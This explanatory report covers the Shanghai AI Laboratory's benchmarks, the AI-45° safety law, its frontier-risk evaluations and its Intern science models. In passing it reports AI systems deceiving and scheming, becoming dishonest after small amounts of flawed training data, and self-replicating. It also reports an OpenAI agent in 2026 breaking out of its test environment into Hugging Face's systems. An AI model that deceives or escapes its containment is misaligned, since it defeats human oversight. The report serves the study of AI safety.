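InternLM-XComposer2, a multimodal model from the InternLM family, came first on MMBench's test set with 78.1%, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max at 75.4% and GPT-4V at 74.3%. Half of the twelve MMBench authors, including Lin and Chen, are also credited on the InternLM2 report. The MMBench team keeps the test answers secret and scores other people's entries on its own server, so in effect one group of colleagues ran the test and developed the winning model.

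In the team's defence, the code and configurations for OpenCompass and MMBench are public, including the exact prompts. Anyone can rerun a public test and look for settings that favour one model. Liu and colleagues also considered whether GPT-4V had lost marks by refusing some questions, mostly requests to identify celebrities. Counting every refusal as a correct answer would have raised its score to only 76.2%, still below the laboratory's model.

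Outside researchers also use MMBench. *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (2023), for example, reports final MMBench results from the official server. More recently, the OpenCompass paper includes a leaderboard of about 50 language models, none of them Intern models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first, and all six tests behind the ranking came from outside the laboratory.

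All this makes crude cheating unlikely. Outsiders can find a dishonest calculation in open code, and would probably notice strange scores when they use the test. But they can't tell from either whether the model's developers had seen the secret questions or answers, or had chosen training data with the test in mind. Even with the best intentions, a team that decides which abilities matter will tend to build models that are good at them. Outside use shows that people find a test convenient and broadly credible, but it is weaker evidence than an audit. The absence of Intern models from the 2026 leaderboard could mean restraint, or that they would have ranked low.

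MMBench is therefore good evidence of how other developers' models differ, but weaker evidence that the laboratory's own model was the best. Having an independent body hold the secret answers would solve most of the problem.

### Lin at SenseTime in 2026

By 2026 the press was introducing Lin as SenseTime's co-founder and chief scientist. In a July interview with Leiphone, Lin expected multimodal models to be AI's next decisive contest after coding, because text leaves out too much of what people see. To illustrate this, Lin pointed to a potted plant in the office and asked whether anyone could describe the exact position of every leaf in words. The day before the interview appeared, Lin chaired a panel on whether multimodality is an add-on to language models or the basis of the next kind of intelligence, according to 智东西's *WAIC五位首席科学家交锋* (2026). According to the headline of an August interview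 on the Chinese web portal NetEase, Lin predicted a moment of multimodal "emergence" within one or two years.

SenseTime's answer is NEO-unify, an architecture announced in March 2026. It has no vision encoder, the component at the centre of InternVL, and learns directly from pixels and words. Lin argues that an encoder loses fine spatial detail when it translates an image for the language model. In April, SenseTime open-sourced SenseNova U1, a model of this type. According to Leiphone, Lin believes that OpenAI and Google had reached the same conclusion about encoders but kept it quiet, while SenseTime chose to be more open. This is the closest Lin comes to commenting on openness, and the remark is more about a research direction than about the reasons for releasing a model.

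In November, Lin criticised the race to build ever larger models. *商汤20%资源投入背后的逻辑* (周, 2026) reports Lin's argument that companies can't count on recovering the cost of one model before competition forces them to train the next. Lin considered blind competition over parameters unhealthy, and cited DeepSeek's 4.1 Flash, a mid-sized model that beat the company's previous Pro version. Lin blamed some of the waste on training data full of impurities and contradictions.

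SenseTime still spends 20% of its resources on research with no planned product, and Lin said it had kept some of this work going however much pressure the business was under. One subject is spatial intelligence, such as predicting how an object will look from another angle. Lin's team found that adding more data made models less reliable at this, because they relied more on general knowledge about objects. Shown a photograph of a hand with six fingers, earlier models counted five. Lin thinks the latest models have probably fixed that mistake. He gave no figures for the finding, and SenseTime, which has far less money than OpenAI, has reason to hope that scale isn't all that matters.

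Lin has also become wary of leaderboards. Lin told the November interviewer that a model that tops a benchmark this month may not do so next month, and that a company without feedback from users is only chasing scores. Lin prefers to judge SenseTime's design model by the share of its images that a client could use without major changes, which Lin puts at 70%. SenseTime measures this itself, which raises the same question of independence as MMBench.

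AI safety and the Shanghai laboratory hardly come up in these remarks. It is unclear whether Lin still has a post at the laboratory. SenseTime's biography says the appointment began in November 2021 and gives no end date. The 2026 articles mention only the company role, but they are about SenseTime, and the July panel was part of a SenseTime forum. A better clue is that Leiphone attributes the early work on NEO to Lin's team and Nanyang Technological University. Lin may still have a title at the laboratory, but by 2026 the work Lin discussed in public was SenseTime's.

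## Zhou Bowen as director: safety, science and open release, 2024 to 2026

Zhou Bowen probably took office as the laboratory's director in April 2024 and first appeared in that role before a large audience in July. Zhou's Tsinghua University faculty page, *Bowen Zhou*, gives 1 April 2024 as the start of Zhou's posts as director and chief scientist. MERICS dates Zhou's leadership from July 2024, the month of Zhou's inaugural speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Some accounts say Zhou led the laboratory from 2023, but that is too early, because the founding director, Tang Xiao'ou, died only that December.

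Zhou worked at IBM from 2003 to 2017, rising from research scientist to director at IBM Research and serving as chief scientist of the Watson group. Zhou then ran cloud computing and AI at JD.com until 2021 and founded the company Frontis.ai.

### The AI-45° Law

In the July 2024 speech, Zhou urged the industry to shift investment towards safety and proposed a rule of thumb, the AI-45° Law. Under this rule, AI should follow the diagonal on a graph of capability (horizontal axis) against safety (vertical axis), so that every gain in capability comes with an equal gain in safety. Short departures to either side are acceptable but long ones are not, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025).

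Below the diagonal, capability is ahead of safety. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI-45° Law*, call this "crippled AI" and think it describes the field today. Above the diagonal, safety is ahead of capability, which may delay innovation unnecessarily, according to *R²AI* (2025), a later restatement of the law. Zhou's rule is unusual in warning against too much caution as well as too little.

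The December 2024 paper, with Zhou as corresponding author, adds two boundaries below the diagonal. The red line marks catastrophic danger, with five examples taken from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists. The examples are AI that copies or improves itself without human control, seeks power, helps to build weapons, carries out cyberattacks or deceives people. The yellow line is an early warning. A model with capabilities below it needs only basic testing, while a model above it needs stricter checks and safeguards.

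Yang and colleagues also propose a three-layer route to trustworthy AI. They borrow the structure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which ranks questions by how much understanding of cause and effect they require.

| Layer | Question on Pearl's ladder | Examples of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate alignment | What is it? | Fine-tuning on good answers; removing the influence of harmful data |
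| Intervenable | What happens if we change something? | Learning from human feedback; altering a model's internal features to see the effect |
| Reflectable | What would have happened after a different choice? | Predicting the consequences of actions; having the model review its own values |

The layers match Pearl's only loosely. Learning from human feedback is in the second layer because people step in during training, but a model trained this way can't necessarily predict the effects of an intervention. The layers are more useful for sorting existing research.

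The paper also defines five levels of trustworthiness: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. Yang and colleagues put the laboratory's own InternLM on the lowest level, along with Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. They put an early version of OpenAI's o1 on the second.

### What would the graph measure?

A 45-degree line means something only if both axes use comparable units, and Yang and colleagues don't define any. Suppose a new version of a model raises its score on a capability test from 40% to 60%, and its score on a safety test from 70% to 80%. In percentage points, the slope is

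10 ÷ 20 = 0.5

so safety is improving half as fast as capability, and the model is drifting away from the diagonal. But we could also count errors. Capability errors have fallen from 60% to 40% and safety errors from 30% to 20%. Both have fallen by a third, which puts the model's progress at exactly 45 degrees. The choice of tests causes the same trouble, because an easy safety test makes any model look better balanced.

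The laboratory gave a partial answer in July 2025 with *SafeWork-R1*, a report on a model that can reason about images and text. The team graphed successive versions of the model with benchmark scores on both axes. They started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B and first trained it on examples of long step-by-step reasoning. Three rounds of reinforcement learning followed, with separate "verifier" models scoring answers for safety, values and knowledge. To discourage needless refusals, the team also trained the safety verifier on 20,000 harmless questions.

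In one example, a user shares a picture of a snowboarder doing a trick in a city and asks how to improve balance. SafeWork-R1 gives the advice, then warns about the risks of snowboarding in urban areas.

The team reports average gains over the original model of 46.54% on safety benchmarks and 13.45% on seven general ones. Taken at face value, these gains give a slope of about 3.5, or an angle of 74 degrees. A steep slope would be desirable if the model began far below the diagonal, but nobody can tell where it began without an agreed zero on each axis. The team nevertheless counts the result as achieving the law. In practice, then, the law has meant that both scores should rise, which is sensible but much weaker than requiring them to rise at the same rate.

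The safety gain may also overstate how safely the model would behave elsewhere. The team matched the risk categories in the safety verifier's training data to those in the evaluation benchmarks. Two of the four main safety tests also have authors from the laboratory. Yang Chao and Qiao Yu worked on MM-SafetyBench, and Wang Yingchun worked on FLAMES.

### Putting the red and yellow lines to use

Also in July 2025, the laboratory applied its red and yellow lines to other developers' models. It had written a risk framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety and governance organization. The framework breaks each danger into the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible.

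*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports results for 18 models, 13 of them open-weight, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine use with monitoring, and one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled use. The developer of a model in the red zone should suspend its development, its use or both.

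| Risk | Where the models fell |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All green |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone given |

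No model reached the red zone, but newer models tended to have lower safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion. Under the 45-degree line, safety should rise along with capability.

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated five of the seven areas, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical risks. The researchers tested 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They found that a model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects when only 1–5% of its training data consisted of flawed examples. Safety reminders in the prompt gave only superficial protection when agents learned bad behavior from their own stored memories and tools. In hacking exercises, the models solved easier tasks quickly but consistently failed those that required long planning.

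Such verdicts go out of date quickly. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had helped draft the five red lines in 2024. He told 程 (2026), in *专访张宏江：全球对AI安全科研的经费投入远远不够*, that he feared AI had now crossed some of them.

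The author lists help identify the safety team. Shao Jing and Hu Xia are the corresponding authors on version 1.5. Yang Chao is first author of the AI-45° paper. Lu Chaochao, who presented the law at a Singapore conference in April 2025, is an author of both papers. Yang, Lu and Wang Yingchun, another author of the AI-45° paper, belonged to the laboratory's Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI. Zhou is also an author of both papers, perhaps partly because he was director.

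### From InternLM to science models

Under Zhou, the laboratory has shifted its main models from general language to science. *Intern-S1* (2025) describes the first of these scientific models, which handles text, images, molecular structures and long series of measurements such as seismic waves. The laboratory used Alibaba's Qwen3-235B as the language component instead of InternLM and joined it to the large vision encoder from InternVL. It then trained the combined model on 5 trillion more tokens of text, over half of them scientific.

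The letter C can mean carbon in a molecule, a base in DNA or an answer in a quiz, but an ordinary language model starts from the same internal representation for all three. Intern-S1 first identifies the kind of notation, then splits it into tokens and represents them using separate rules for each kind. As a result, each token can hold up to 70% more chemical notation than in the other models in the team's comparison.

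The laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro on 4 February 2026. It has a trillion parameters but runs only about 22 billion at a time, because it uses a mixture of experts, a design in which only a few of many sub-networks process each piece of input. Intern-S1-Pro uses eight of its 512 experts for each piece. An ordinary system picks the eight with the highest scores, even if they are all on the same processors, which can then run out of memory while others sit idle. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes how the team instead divided the experts into eight groups of 64, spread over different processors, and had the model pick the highest-scoring expert from each group. This balances the work perfectly, though the model may have to skip a high-scoring expert that comes second in its group. The team made the new experts from those in Intern-S1, so Intern-S1-Pro also descends from Qwen.

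In August 2026 the laboratory followed with *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), whose main model has 397 billion parameters and is designed for long research tasks with software tools. Users can also attach a "memory", a small separate model trained on one field. For each next token, the system blends the two models' predictions:

p = (1 − λ) · p(main model) + λ · p(memory)

A third component sets λ, the memory's share of the blend, each time. If the main model gives the right token a probability of 0.2, the memory gives it 0.8 and λ is 0.3, the blended probability is 0.38. A biology memory raised the average score on a set of biology tasks from 56.92 to 60.32 without changing the main model. The final Intern-S2 was available for download by September, according to Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Intern Large Models* page.

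### Research after coding

Zhou justifies this change of direction by arguing that research will be the next big frontier for AI after coding. In an interview with 黄 (2026), *浦江实验室首席科学家周伯文：AI不应止于“工具革命”，要成为“革命的工具”*, he said that the usable share of AI-written code had risen from under 5% to over 88% in a year and a half. AI lagged far behind in research, where most of the best models scored below 50 on a test that the laboratory developed with 100 scientists from ten fields. Zhou said that AI successfully completed about 3% of real research tasks from start to finish, with no clear improvement in over a year.

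Zhou explained the difference in a September speech, printed in *周伯文：“AGI4S六问”之再思考* (周, 2026). A programmer can run code, see at once whether it works and learn from any failure. An experiment may take months, and researchers rarely publish the ones that fail. Even expert feedback can be wrong, as when one conference rejects a paper and the next names it the best of the year. Zhou wants AI systems to propose hypotheses, test them in automated laboratories and learn from the complete record, including the failures.

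The laboratory's new research platform, 书生·端砚, is an attempt to do this. According to Zhou, it helped a team at Wuhan University cut the development of an electrochemical process from 5–10 years to 1–2. Zhou has an interest in calling research the next frontier, since he is launching a research platform, but the argument about feedback is a good one. It would also explain why AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in laboratory science, because a proof can be checked without waiting for an experiment. Zhou's own example was a proof that 10,000 AI agents produced in 88 hours for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids.

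### Zhou on safety, openness and China

In June 2026 Zhou criticised companies that build a model first and add safety measures afterwards, according to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026). The criticism partly applies to SafeWork-R1, whose team also started with a finished model and made it safer later, although they changed the model itself, which goes deeper than putting a filter around it.

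In July, Zhou told 范 and 江 (2026), in *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当*, that balancing development and safety was more like climbing a mountain, where each step up needs a safe footing, than a tug-of-war. Zhou also compared AI to a tiger cub that looks sweet when small but may later turn on people. 界面新闻's *周伯文：AI可以代表人行动，但不能代表人负责* (2026) reports that Zhou set a stricter condition when closing the main forum of that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, saying that people should never hand over authority to AI faster than they learn to verify it. This condition is easier to apply than the 45-degree line because it doesn't require a common scale.

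Zhou treated open release as a commercial question, saying that open and closed models each had value and that companies should choose according to their business model. Zhang Hongjiang told Cheng that open-weight models carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones because they are easy to fine-tune. Zhou's verification rule also seems to imply more caution with open weights, since a developer can't take them back once others have downloaded them, but Zhou did not make the connection in that interview.

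Zhou also praised China's growing role in AI governance. Zhou told 范 and 江 that Beijing had a consistent policy of balancing development and security, while American policy swung between the two parties and Europeans disagreed among themselves.

Zhou runs a state-backed laboratory and is vice-chairman of a government committee on AI standards, so we can infer little about Zhou's private views from the praise. Zhou's balanced view of safety is also close to the official one. Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The June criticism is more informative, but Zhou aimed it at companies, and it appeared in the magazine of China's internet regulator. The views may still be sincere, as Zhou has argued for more safety research since Zhou's first speech as director.

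### Safety tests for the laboratory's own models

Neither edition of the risk report covers an Intern model. Timing may explain the first omission, because testing ended on 10 July 2025, before the Intern-S1 report came out. For the second edition, Liu and colleagues accepted models released up to 31 January 2026 and included some as small as 27 billion parameters. Intern-S1-Pro came out four days after that cutoff, but Intern-S1 had been public for months, so timing doesn't explain its omission.

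The tests did cover some related models. The 2025 report included Qwen3-8B, the basis of the small version of Intern-S1, and the 2026 edition included a version of Qwen3-235B. But these models lacked the laboratory's scientific training, which could change the risks.

The laboratory's release documents contain little information about safety testing. *Towards AI4S 2.0*, the announcement of Intern-S1-Pro, promises free commercial use and does not mention safety tests. The Intern-S2-Preview team lists "safety alignment" among its training data, which is not evidence of testing. The best example of published testing involves a version of InternVL3 that the SafeWork-R1 team retrained and evaluated for safety. The laboratory may well have done more testing in private, since its evaluation platform has tested nearly a hundred large models, according to Xinhua Silk Road.

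In September 2026, the laboratory's Hugging Face page listed Atria Dawn Preview, an open-weight model for research and engineering. Its developers, whose contact addresses are at Fudan University, built it on a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports a score of 86.5 on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, the highest of the models compared. The paper calls for "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, but all 16 benchmarks in its main comparison measure what the model can do, not whether it would refuse to help an attacker.

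Concordia AI has since turned to this problem with a different partner, Z.ai. In November 2026 it published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which it wrote with Z.ai staff specifically for open-weight models.

The gap matters most in chemistry and biology. The Intern-S1 team reports that its model beats the best closed models at planning how to make molecules and predicting reaction conditions. Those skills are useful to chemists, but some could also help someone make a chemical weapon. The laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone in the chemistry and biology area for most of the models it tested in 2025, and it left this area out of the 2026 update.
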